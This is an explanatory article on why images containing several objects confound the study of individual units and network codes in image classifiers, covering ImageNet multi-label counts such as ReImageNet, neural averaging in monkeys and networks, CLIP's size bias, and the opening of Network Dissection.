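# Isolating one object at a time when studying neurons in image networks

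## Why several objects in one image confuse the study of neurons

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of classes. The classifiers that researchers study most are neural networks, and many were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish", "jeep" and "tiger". Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels. Nobody programs the network to look for stripes or whiskers, so people have to find out afterwards what its parts detect.

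The network computes in layers. In a convolutional network, a layer slides a set of small learned filters across the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, and each number, or activation, measures how strongly the filter responds at one position in the image. Researchers call a filter together with its map a channel, a unit or, by analogy with the brain, a neuron. The last block of layers in ResNet18, a small standard classifier, has 512 units, so each grid position has a list of 512 activations, called its activation vector. Vision transformers, a newer design, divide the image into patches and compute a vector for each patch, and most of the same terms apply.

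In an ordinary convolutional network, each activation in an early layer depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. The receptive field is a small patch of pixels in the first layer and grows with depth, because each position takes input from several positions in the layer below. In a standard vision transformer, the activations for each patch can depend on every other patch from the first layer on.

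People who study image networks want to know what inside them represents a class. It might be a single unit that fires (takes a high activation) for tigers, or a network code, which is a pattern of activity across many units that recurs whenever a tiger appears. The obvious way to find either is to show the network many photographs labelled "tiger" and look for activity that recurs. Lee and Vijayan (2024) start from this idea in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, then point out a problem with it. A photograph of a tiger may show it walking along a river, climbing a tree or playing with other tigers. The river and the tree activate units too, and if tigers often stand near rivers, the activity caused by the river also recurs. ImageNet gives only one class name per photograph, which doesn't show where the tiger is.

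They isolate the region of interest, the part of the image that holds the object under study, in this case a tiger. They leave out confounding objects, meaning anything else in the image that causes activity a researcher could mistake for a response to the tiger. The region can be a bounding box, a rectangle around the tiger that usually includes some background at the corners, or a mask, which follows the tiger's outline pixel by pixel. Everything outside the object, including other objects and the background, is its context.

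### Three ways a second object misleads

A researcher who sorts activations by class name attributes all of the network's activity on a photograph labelled "tiger" to the tiger, even when other things in the photograph caused some of it. Those other things may be grass or water, or they may belong to ImageNet classes of their own, since some ImageNet photographs show objects of several classes. They distort the results when they appear more often with one class than with the rest. With enough photographs, an object that appears equally often in every class does little harm, because it raises the average activity for all classes alike.

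Researchers also lose information when they reduce a feature map to one number per image, which they must do to compare images quickly. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, averaged the activations over the entire map, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did the same. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) and *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) also average over all positions. Others take the maximum. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, do this when they need one value per image from values computed patch by patch. Both operations discard the position. Suppose a map has 49 positions, of which the tiger covers 10 and the river 20, and a unit has activation 1 on the river and 0 elsewhere.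 The average is 20/49, or about 0.41, and the maximum is 1, even though the unit is inactive at all ten of the tiger's positions.

Reading only the activations at the tiger's positions partly solves this problem, but an activation on the tiger's flank has a receptive field that may stretch well into the river, so the water's pixels can still raise or lower it. In a fully connected layer, of the kind that older classifiers have near the output, there are no tiger positions to read, because each unit takes input from the entire grid below it. Only changing the photograph itself can then show how much the river contributed to the unit's activity.

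### A selective unit that has nothing to do with tigers

The usual score for how closely a unit goes with a class is the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience. For each class, take the unit's mean activity over all images of that class. Call the highest of these means μ_max and the mean over all the other classes μ_rest. Then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

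Activations in these networks cannot be negative, so the index ranges from 0 to 1. A unit scores 0 if its average activation is the same for every class, and 1 if it is active for only one class.

Suppose a unit detects water, scoring 1 for an image if water is visible anywhere and 0 otherwise. Water appears in 40 of 100 tiger photographs and in 10 of 100 photographs of other things, and no other class has a higher mean than "tiger". The two means are 0.40 and 0.10, so the index is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6. This rates the unit as fairly selective for tigers, even though tigers have no effect on it. If we read the unit only inside the tiger's own region, and assume that water outside the region doesn't affect the reading, its activity is 0 in all 100 tiger photographs. If we do the same for the other classes, and assume that none of their labelled objects is water, both means are 0. The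 formula then becomes zero divided by zero. To handle this case, Leavitt and Morcos add one ten-millionth to the denominator, which gives a silent unit an index of 0.

The index depends only on the ratio of the two means. If water appeared in 4 of every 100 tiger photographs and 1 of every 100 others, the index would also be 0.6, though the unit would miss 96 of every 100 tigers. The index also doesn't show how often the unit fires for images without tigers. With 1,000 classes of 100 photographs each and the original frequencies, the water unit fires for 40 tiger photographs and 9,990 others, so about 99.6 percent of the images that activate it contain no tiger.

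Something close to this happens in a real network. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded units in AlexNet, an early and much-studied classifier, over 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. One unit in a fully connected layer had an index of 0.92 for the Monarch butterfly, and 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most were Monarchs. Although both measures suggest a butterfly detector, the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and at the threshold that best separated butterflies from the rest, over 99 percent of the images above it showed something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are merely more common in Monarch photographs. The index can't show whether those features lie on the butterfly's wings or in its surroundings.

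It is harder to say how often the cause lies outside the object, but there is one large count. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) describes a procedure in which people look at the features a classifier uses to predict a class, with heatmaps of where each one is active, and mark them as core (part of the object) or spurious (something that accompanies it). *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) completed this for all 1,000 classes, with five features each. People marked 4,370 pairings of class and feature as core and 630 as spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. People judged each feature from a handful of images, so some of these labels are unreliable. On a wider set of photographs, 547 of the 630 spurious pairings held up, which is still roughly one in nine of all pairings.

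Chiaburu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activation vectors as combinations of a larger stock of features. In a small survey, most participants interpreted one feature as "water" and another as "branches", as did a language model working from captions of the image patches. Although the photographs came from datasets built around single objects, the surroundings still had their own features.

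If the network has learned to treat water as evidence for tigers, a water unit is part of how it recognises them. I think a researcher studying what moves the classifier towards the answer "tiger" should therefore include that unit, but one studying what represents the tiger should not. Researchers cannot tell from a high selectivity index whether a unit represents the tiger or only contributes to the classification.

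A high selectivity index also does not show that the network needs the unit. When Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time in image networks, removing highly selective ones did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Leavitt and Morcos later penalised selectivity during training. One network lost no accuracy when they cut its average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5, and lost about 2 percent when they cut it by a factor of about 20. They take this as a reason to study activity across many units. That is sensible, but it does not separate the river from the tiger. Activation vectors from the water's positions recur across tiger photographs, just as the activity of single water units does, so a search for recurring patterns will find them.

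### Several objects, or several meanings?

Some units respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives an example from the classifier InceptionV1, in which a single unit responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes such units as responding to mixtures of unrelated inputs. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible causes. The network may encode concepts along directions that do not line up with single units, or it may encode more concepts in a layer than the layer has units, so that concepts have to share units, which is called superposition.

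Co-occurrence can produce the same pattern. The photographs that most strongly activate the water unit are labelled tiger, canoe, pelican and hippopotamus, so a researcher who relies on the labels will list four meanings for a unit that has one. The shared feature can also be a small detail. *TinyEmo* (2024), a paper on recognising emotions in images, reports a neuron whose ten strongest images were mostly babies and cats, all with their mouths open. When the researchers edited a picture of a cat to close its mouth, the activation fell from 3.29 to 1.84. More than half of the activation remained, so in this one picture the open mouth explains only part of the response.

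When two concepts are associated in the data, a direction across many units can also come to represent both. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) studied concept vectors, which are directions computed from examples of a concept, using artificial images of coloured shapes. When red and triangles were not associated in the data, the vector for one responded to the other no more than to random images. The paper attributes the mixed meanings it found elsewhere to associations between concepts and to the way training tends to push mutually exclusive concepts apart. Superposition could not be the cause, because these networks had more neurons than features.

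Co-occurrence and polysemanticity require different evidence. To show co-occurrence, a researcher removes the companion object and checks whether the activity disappears. *AnyBottle* (2026), a procedure for naming units automatically, includes this check by cropping the object out of its scene and testing whether the unit still fires. To show polysemanticity, a researcher must establish that the unit responds to each candidate on its own and that the candidates don't share some overlooked feature. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) offers a test for such a shared feature, using a filter that responds to cats and cars. If the filter detects one thing that cats and cars have in common, a single, inseparable computation produces both responses, but if it has two meanings, the network should contain a distinct computation for each. *PURE* (2024) likewise separates a neuron's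 meanings by the connections that feed it, on the grounds that activations depend on every feature present in the input.

Isolating the tiger therefore settles only the first diagnosis. A unit that responds to both tiger fur and water stays active when the tiger appears alone. A researcher can correctly conclude that the unit responds to tigers, but this test doesn't reveal that it also responds to water.

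### Locate, exclude, read

Isolating the activity due to the tiger takes three steps. First, the researcher locates the tiger with a box or mask from human annotators or another model. Any error in this outline affects every later step. Second, the researcher removes the rest of the scene. Dropping the activations outside the region is easy, but those inside it may still reflect the surroundings because their receptive fields can extend beyond the region. Covering or cutting away the surrounding pixels prevents this, but gives the network an image unlike those it trained on. Third, the researcher measures the remaining activity. The measurement can be one unit's average activation over the region, a set of activation vectors, or how much each activation contributed to the score for "tiger".

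## ImageNet: how many images show more than the labelled class

How much a researcher has to cut away depends on what share of ImageNet photographs show something besides the labelled object. People have measured this share at least five times, counting only objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their results range from 11 to 33 percent, mostly because their counting methods differ.

### Where the single label comes from

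*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators collected its images. They took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and entered each class name and its synonyms into several image search engines. They also searched for names combined with their parent category, such as "whippet dog", and searched in several languages. Each image's label came from the query that found it, so a photograph returned for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet.

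Workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then checked the results. Each worker saw a description of one class and a grid of candidate photographs, and was told to select every photograph that contained an object of that class and to ignore clutter. Nobody asked the workers what else was in the picture or which object was the main one, and they didn't know what the other classes were. A photograph can therefore be labelled with an object in its background. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows a wedding photograph labelled "picket fence" because there is a fence behind the couple, although the foreground contains four other ImageNet classes: a groom, a gown, a suit and a bow tie.

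Tsipras and colleagues studied how often ImageNet photographs show more than one object, using 10,000 images from the validation set, the 50,000 images (50 per class) that researchers use to test classifiers. For each photograph, they combined the original label with the top five predictions from each of ten classifiers, and workers discarded the implausible labels. A new group of workers then chose one label for each distinct object and named the main object. They found at least two objects in 2,156 of the photographs. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one.

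Classifiers were more than 10 percent less accurate on the photographs with several objects. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the name of any object in the picture, so many of the apparent mistakes were correct answers about a different object. But even on the 650 photographs whose label is not the main object, the classifiers gave the original label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform, but those labelled "military uniform" seldom show the helmet. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the classifiers have learned this difference.

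Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) report in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that 87 percent of the photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and 78 percent a keyboard. A classifier that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label on about 30 percent of these photographs, but two strong classifiers matched it on 71.1 percent. They had evidently learned something about which pictures a search for "desktop computer" returns. For someone looking for the code of "desktop computer", the monitor poses the same problem as the river beside the tiger.

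### ReImageNet

The most thorough count so far covers the whole validation set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, a new set of labels made by seven annotators whom the team recruited and trained. The annotators worked through the classes in 97 groups of related ones, so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labelling, they looked through the photographs of each class and wrote a working definition, because the official names are often misleading. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped tabby cats, oncillas (a small wild cat) and tigers.

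For each photograph, a detection model proposed five boxes and a second model listed the 20 most likely classes. The annotators could accept, change or ignore these proposals. They drew a box with a moderate margin around each object and gave it one or more class names. If five or more objects of one class appeared together, a single box could cover them all.

Volkov and colleagues first tried to label every object in each picture that belonged to an ImageNet class. Some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from context, so the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. They then changed the rule to labelling only what stands out on first viewing. This rule can still produce many labels. One photograph that ImageNet labels "computer mouse" now has eight, including "desk", "sweatshirt" and "window shade".

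The annotators are now going over the photographs a second time, with suggestions from large language models that accept images. In an earlier trial, the annotators reviewed difficult photographs for which one such model, GPT-4o, had given a different answer from theirs, and they adopted or incorporated its answer in about half the cases. Careful annotators evidently miss things, though Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may also sway them.

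ReImageNet gives more than one label to 16,666 of the 50,000 validation photographs, or 33.3 percent, and nearly half of these have at least three. About 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, which appears to include the 3.8 percent of photographs that contain no object from any ImageNet class. One correct label that differs from the original is given to 2,763 photographs, 1,387 have several correct labels that don't include the original, and 1,886 have no valid label. Together these make 6,036 photographs, or 12.1 percent. On average, six of the 50 validation photographs in a class don't show what the label names.

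A photograph with several labels doesn't always show several objects. A woollen cardigan is labelled both "cardigan" and "wool", and every agaric is also labelled "mushroom". ReImageNet has at least two boxes with different labels in 15,754 photographs, or 31.5 percent of the set, which is closer to the number needed for studying individual neurons. Even there, the second box may surround part of the first object, such as a car's wheel, which should be kept when isolating the car. A photograph of three tigers counts as single-label, although someone who wants to measure the activity due to one tiger must still account for the other two.

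The second object often determines the network's prediction. Among the photographs with several labels, EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in the comparison, predicted the label of the largest box 58.8 percent of the time. When there was a second-largest box with its own label, EVA-02 predicted that label 32.7 percent of the time (some predictions matched both boxes).

### Why the earlier counts are lower

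Volkov and colleagues list four earlier counts, all lower, including one from Label Errors, a study of wrong labels in several test sets.

| Count | Validation images | Where the candidate labels came from | More than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label Errors | 5,440 | a study of labelling errors | 11.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | six models; people checked 24,889 images | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | the first answer of each of 72 models | 18.3% |
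| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | the top five answers of ten models | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | trained annotators, with model proposals | 33.3% |

In the three counts in the middle of the table, people could only confirm labels that a model had proposed. Beyer and colleagues also kept the original label without human review whenever all six models predicted it. They therefore counted just over half of the photographs as single-label, although all six models can predict "tiger" for a photograph that also shows another object. Among the photographs that people did check, about 29 percent had several labels (some of them synonyms), close to the one third in ReImageNet.

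Shankar and colleagues had people review more predictions, but a label could count only if some model had ranked it first, and models seldom rank a small object in a corner first. Tsipras and colleagues drew on the top five predictions, which gave minor objects a better chance of being counted. Their count was higher even though they asked for only one label per object, which rules out synonyms. ReImageNet's annotators could draw a box around anything they recognised. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to their exhaustive initial labelling, so the 33.3 percent probably still includes some objects that a viewer would overlook at first glance.

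The 11.0 percent from Label Errors is a poor guide to the whole dataset, because the sample is unusual. EVA-02 matches the original label on only 63.2 percent of these 5,440 photographs, compared with 90.7 percent of the full validation set.

The literature gives two quite different rates for Shankar and colleagues. They report 18.2 percent, and Volkov and colleagues count 3,657 of the same 20,000 photographs, or 18.3 percent. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) credits them with 30.0 percent, from a sample of 1,000 photographs. The most likely explanation is a second review. After the first count, five people labelled 2,000 photographs, 1,000 of them from the validation set, and then reviewed the labels again with their own answers added to the models'. They added labels to 531 of the 2,000. If the sample started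 at about 18 percent, only about 120 of its 1,000 validation photographs had to gain a second label for the rate to reach 30 percent. Shankar and colleagues don't state the 30.0 percent in their main text, so this is an inference, but it fits the rest of the table, where the rate rises when people have more candidate labels to consider and know the classes better.

The same caution applies to ImageNetV2, a later test set built by repeating the original procedure. Anzaku and colleagues find multiple labels on about 48 percent of its photographs, against about 16 percent of the original validation set. They labelled ImageNetV2 themselves, but for the original set they used labels from Beyer and colleagues, who left half of the photographs unchecked. ReImageNet finds multiple labels on 33.3 percent of the original set, so much of the difference may come from the labelling.

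### Crops with exactly one annotated object

Volkov and colleagues used the boxes to test classifiers on one object at a time. They first cropped tightly around every box, which gave 96,051 crops covering 33 percent of the photograph on average. For a second set, called ExCrops, they discarded every box that overlapped another, then expanded each remaining box in all four directions as far as possible without overlapping a neighbour. This left 38,628 crops, each with exactly one annotated object, covering 82 percent of the photograph on average.

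EVA-02 was correct on 91.4 percent of the full photographs, 77.8 percent of the ExCrops and 58.0 percent of the tight crops. Across the eight models in this test, accuracy was 9.6 to 13.6 points lower on the ExCrops than on full photographs, and 15.7 to 33.5 points lower on the tight crops. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the context around an object helps the models recognise it. That is plausible, but the tests also differ in other ways. On a full photograph, the name of any annotated object counts as correct, whereas on a crop only one object's name does. The tight crops also include the overlapping objects that the ExCrops leave out, and many of those may be partly hidden or hard to tell apart from their neighbours.

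For studying units, the ExCrops isolate objects less than their description suggests. If a photograph has only one box, no other box limits its expansion, so the crop becomes the entire photograph. For example, a crop of a tiger beside a river can include the whole river, because "river" isn't an ImageNet class and so has no box.

### What this means for studies of units

None of the counts above includes objects outside the 1,000 classes. A few kinds of scenery, such as cliffs and lakesides, are classes, but trees, rivers and hands mostly go uncounted. In the photograph of the computer mouse, the annotators labelled a sweatshirt and a T-shirt, but they would have had no label for a hand on the mouse. The share of photographs containing something that could confound a study of units must be well above a third, even after subtracting those whose second label names only a part or a material.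 Keeping only the 28,685 photographs whose original label is the only one in ReImageNet would not avoid the problem, because they would still include the water that made the selectivity index misleading earlier.

Those 28,685 photographs also amount to only about 29 per class. Researchers usually extract class codes from the training set, which has more than a thousand photographs per class on average, but ReImageNet has no boxes for that set. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the validation set is enough for studying systematic problems, because ImageNet's creators built both sets with the same procedure. Volkov and colleagues more cautiously make no claims about the training set and point to earlier evidence that its images differ from the validation images. Even if the one-third rate carries over, researchers can't use it to locate the tiger in a particular training photograph.

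*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes one automatic effort to label the training set in more detail, in which a large classifier called EfficientNet-L2 replaced each image's single label with several labels and their locations. Training on these labels improved accuracy slightly, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), but that is weak evidence that each location is right. A classifier that has learned to associate water with tigers may well mark some of the water as tiger. Anyone who finds regions automatically in the training images, as Second Thought Certification does, can at least run the same method on the validation set and compare its regions with the ReImageNet boxes.

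## How units respond when two objects are shown together

Cropping a photograph to the tiger in it, or reading a unit only at the tiger's positions, is meant to show what the tiger contributes to the unit's activity in the full scene. This works only if some rule relates the unit's response to the scene to its responses to each object alone. Suppose a unit has activation 10 for a tiger alone and 2 for a river alone. Its activation for a photograph of both might be the sum (12), the larger value (10) or the average (6). Neuroscientists first tested such rules on brain cells, and others later repeated the experiment on artificial networks.

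### Averaging in the monkey brain

In *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo (2005) recorded single neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of three monkeys. This area contains the highest stages of the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects. The monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point while pictures appeared five times a second, each for a tenth of a second.

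Two of the monkeys saw a star, a cross and a triangle at three positions, alone and in every combination of two or three. The third saw cars, faces and silhouettes that the researchers could morph gradually from one shape into another. For each of this monkey's neurons, they paired a shape that the neuron responded to strongly with others that ranged from very similar to very different. The objects never touched or overlapped, and the background was plain grey.

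Of the 104 neurons, 79 responded to at least one object alone. Zoccolan and colleagues plotted each neuron's response to a pair against the sum of its responses to the two objects shown alone. The points would lie on a line of slope 1 if neurons added their responses, or 0.5 if they averaged them. The measured slope was 0.55. For triplets, averaging would give a slope of 0.33, and the measured slope was 0.37.

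With their data, the researchers could test only the 34 most selective neurons individually. In these, averaging explained a median of 63 percent of the non-noise variation across pairs, and a line with a freely chosen slope and intercept explained only slightly more, 67 percent. Individual neurons therefore departed from the averaging rule, but the departures almost disappeared when the researchers pooled the responses of just 15 cells.

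The maximum was harder to rule out. Responses to pairs correlated almost equally well with the larger single response (0.91) and with the sum (0.92), because under either rule a neuron that responds strongly to single objects also responds strongly to pairs. The researchers therefore selected pairs in which the weaker object, shown alone, produced less than half the response of the stronger. The response to these pairs was typically 70 percent of the response to the stronger object alone, close to the 68 percent or so expected from averaging and well below the 100 percent expected from the maximum. In about one neuron in eight, the response fell by less than 5 percent, which is close to the maximum.

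Even an object that had no measurable effect on a neuron when shown alone reduced the neuron's response to a preferred object. Unlike the confounding object in the earlier water unit example, which activated the unit, this kind reduces the response, so a researcher who looks only for objects that activate the unit will miss it.

The neurons evidently gave an intermediate response on each trial. Shifts of attention could have produced the same averages if a monkey attended to one object on half of the trials and to the other on the rest, and each neuron responded only to the attended object. But the responses would then have varied more from trial to trial, with a ratio of variance to mean of about 1.24. The observed ratio was 1.05, close to the 1 expected from ordinary random firing.

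### Divisive normalization

The usual explanation for averaging is divisive normalization. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* defines it as a neuron's excitatory input divided by a factor that represents the activity of a pool of nearby neurons. In a simple form,

response = E / (σ + P)

where E is the neuron's excitatory input, P is the activity of the pool, and σ is a positive constant that keeps the response finite when the pool is quiet. If two objects A and B each add to the input and to the pool, the response to both is

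response to A and B = (E_A + E_B) / (σ + P_A + P_B)

Suppose σ is negligible, each object raises the pool's activity by 100, and the neuron's input is 1,000 from A and 200 from B. The response is then 10 to A alone and 2 to B alone. Both together give 1,200 divided by 200, or 6, which is the average of the two single responses. The formula also explains how an object that gives the neuron no input can still reduce its response to another object, since both objects add to the pool's activity.

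A larger σ moves the result from the average towards the sum. If σ is 0.22 times the pool activity that one object causes, the response is 0.55 of the sum for a pair and 0.38 for a triplet, close to the measured slopes. This is only a rough check, since the slopes fell to 0.44 and 0.27 when Zoccolan and colleagues scaled each neuron's responses by its largest response.

If one object excites the pool more than the other, the response is an average weighted towards that object. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, studied regions where neighbouring neurons prefer the same category, such as faces. In a face-preferring region, a face excites the pool far more than most other objects do. Suppose a face raises the pool's activity by 900 and a second object raises it by 100. If the neuron's response is again 10 to the face alone and 2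 to the other object alone, its response to the pair is 9.2, nearly the same as to the face alone. Bao and Tsao found this winner-take-all behaviour in some cases and weighted averaging in others, depending on the objects' categories, positions and contrast.

Attention can also change the weights while the picture stays the same, so the brain can partly isolate an object without removing the others. Zoccolan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cueing a monkey to attend to one of two objects moved its neurons' responses closer to those for that object alone. *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* (Lee and Maunsell, 2009) reproduces key effects of this kind with a model in which attention acts only through normalization.

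However, averaging alone is weak evidence for normalization. Zoccolan and colleagues note that models built from repeated maximum operations can produce similar results, and most of the monkey studies fitted a weighted average without testing the normalization formula directly.

### The same test in artificial networks

In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They placed 49 greyscale objects at each of three positions, giving 147 single-object images, and made 200 random pairs and 200 random triplets. They kept only units whose activation varied with the object at all three positions, because a unit that responds to only one position can't be used to test how responses to objects combine. This excluded the early layers, where receptive fields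 are too small.

In the layer just before the class probabilities, the slope was 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for triplets. The slopes fell almost steadily from earlier to later layers, approaching the monkey values. Several other networks without feedback connections gave similar results.

An untrained VGG-16 with random weights matched the averaging rule perfectly, but only because its activations were nearly the same for every image, with a correlation of 0.98 between any two natural images. A unit that gives 10 for A, 10 for B and 10 for both has a pair response of exactly half the sum, even though it isn't combining separate responses to A and B. A slope of 0.5 is therefore informative only if the units also respond differently to different objects.

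VGG-16 has no connections within a layer through which other units could divide a unit's response, so its approximate averaging must arise in another way. Negative weights probably contribute. For example, if the "goldfish bowl" unit has negative weights on water features, the river will lower its activation.

In *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023) criticise Jacob and colleagues for summarising all units with a single slope. If one unit has a slope of 0.2 and another 0.8, the mean is 0.5 even though neither unit averages its responses to the two objects. They compared five networks with brain scans of ten people who had viewed bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes, alone and in pairs. In the lateral occipital cortex, the human counterpart of the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, the mean slope across the most reliable small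 volumes of tissue was 0.57.

In 8 of the 15 network layers tested, the mean slope did not differ detectably from the human one. But layers with similar mean slopes still differed in how their responses scattered around the line. The responses of a GoogLeNet layer with a mean slope of 0.53 did not scatter as the brain's did, while those of a ResNet-50 layer with a slope of 0.58 came much closer.

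Mocz and colleagues then compared whole patterns of activity, which matter more than single units for anyone looking for network codes. In the human data, the average of the patterns for two single objects predicted the pattern for the pair about as well as a repeated measurement of the pair did. In the higher layers of the networks, the patterns for pairs deviated significantly from the average. One network had feedback connections, but its single-unit results were no closer to the brain's than those of the other networks. Mocz and colleagues conclude that objects shown together alter each other's representations in these networks.

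### Recovering the first object's share

The three rules have different consequences for a researcher who wants to infer a unit's response to the tiger alone from its response to the whole scene. The table uses the unit from the start of this section, which has an activation of 10 for the tiger alone and 2 for the river alone.

| Rule | Tiger and river together | Effect of removing the river | Working back to the tiger alone |
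|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | falls by 2 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Maximum | 10 | no change | 10, if the tiger is known to be the stronger |
| Average | 6 | rises by 4 | 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 |

Subtracting the river's own response gives the right answer only if the unit adds the two responses. If the unit averages them, subtraction gives 4, less than half of the right answer. If the unit takes the maximum, the combined response of 10 is exactly the stronger object's response, but a researcher can infer only that the river's own response was no higher than 10.

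To work out the response to one object from an average, the researcher also has to know how many objects there are. If the scene also contains a tree that the unit does not respond to, the response drops from 6 to 4, and the calculation for two objects gives 6 for the tiger instead of 10. The monkey experiments used two or three shapes on a grey screen, but in a photograph nobody can say whether the grass, the sky and the tiger's shadow count as objects, or how much weight each has.

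"The tiger's share" can also mean either the tiger's contribution to the unit's activation in the full scene or the unit's activation for the tiger alone. Under averaging, the tiger contributes 5 of the scene's total activation of 6, but the activation for the tiger alone is 10. A method that divides up the activation in the intact photograph should give 5, a method that cuts out the tiger should give 10, and both can be correct.

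### Larger objects dominate in CLIP

An object's weight depends partly on its size. Researchers have studied this in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and captions on the web. CLIP turns a whole image into one list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings this embedding close to that of the matching caption.

Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, used 3D software to make scenes of two to five objects, drawn from a set of 72, and controlled the objects' positions and sizes. They compared each scene's embedding with the embeddings of images showing one object alone, and recorded which object was the closest match. In scenes with one large and three small objects, the closest match was the large object 65 percent of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and between 60 and 87 percent of the time across seven related models. Without any bias, each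 object would be the closest match 25 percent of the time. The bias toward large objects also appeared in a second set of about 85,000 images made from 17 simple shapes, such as cubes and stars.

The effect was weaker in COCO, a collection of real photographs of everyday scenes. The largest object won 37 to 44 percent of comparisons with single-object images and 45 to 51 percent of comparisons with object names. In Volkov and colleagues' count, EVA-02 similarly tended to name the object in the largest box.

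Abbasi and colleagues attribute the preference to the way vision transformers summarise an image. One special vector combines information from all the patches, giving each patch a weight called attention, and a larger object covers more patches. They found that larger objects received more total attention. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since total attention would grow with size even if every patch received the same amount.

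The average over a feature map has the same bias. If the activation is 10 at the tiger's 10 positions and 2 at the river's 20, the mean over those 30 positions is about 4.7, which is closer to the river's value than to the tiger's.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that an image's embedding moves away from the name of any one object as the number of objects in the image grows. Beyond six to eight objects, images of random noise are about as close to the name. The embedding still holds some information about individual objects, however. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the attributes of particular objects from the embeddings of computer-generated scenes. Their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, which is still well above chance. A classifier can therefore recover some information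 about a small object even when the similarity comparison misses it.

CLIP may also merge an object with the one beside it. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows heatmaps for a photograph of a person and a motorcycle. The map for "motorcycle" includes the person, while the map for "person" shows almost no response. The paper infers that CLIP starts from the most prominent object and encodes the context along with it, but a few heatmaps are weak evidence for such a general claim.

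### Grass near animals

Some units respond to a combination of objects, so no rule based on single objects will work for them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, which writes a short description of each unit in a network. Its opening example is a unit in a network trained to classify scenes. The unit is active on grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby.

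MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most and the regions of those images where its activation is high. The paper states that these regions do not completely characterise a unit. They also can't show how the unit responds to a meadow image outside those 15. The grass unit is therefore an illustration and lacks the controlled comparisons that Zoccolan and colleagues made.

Suppose a controlled test confirmed the description, with activation 0 for grass alone, 0 for a cow alone and 8 for a cow on grass. The sum, maximum and average of the two separate responses are all 0, so all three rules predict no activation for the cow on grass, even though the unit is strongly active.

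The usual ways of isolating the grass would then give contradictory results. Reading the activations at the grass positions in the intact photograph gives 8, because the receptive fields there extend to the cow, and a researcher may call this a grass unit. Cutting out the grass and showing it alone gives 0, and the researcher may conclude that the unit has nothing to do with grass. To discover that the unit responds to the combination, the researcher would have to show the network the grass, the cow, both and neither, and allow for any side effects of the editing. A search for the code of "tiger" that uses only isolated tigers would likewise miss a unit that fires for tigers in water.

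## Network Dissection: matching units to labelled pixels

Testing a unit with the grass, the cow, both and neither takes a lot of editing. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used unedited photographs in which people had already outlined the objects, and checked whether each unit's strongest activity fell inside the outlines of one kind of thing. A unit that is active on the river gets the label "water", even if many of the photographs show tigers beside the river.

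### From labelled pixels to a score

The photographs come from five existing collections, which Bau and colleagues merged into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, colours, textures and whole scenes. People had labelled most of the photographs pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to the entire image, and a program assigned the colour labels. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

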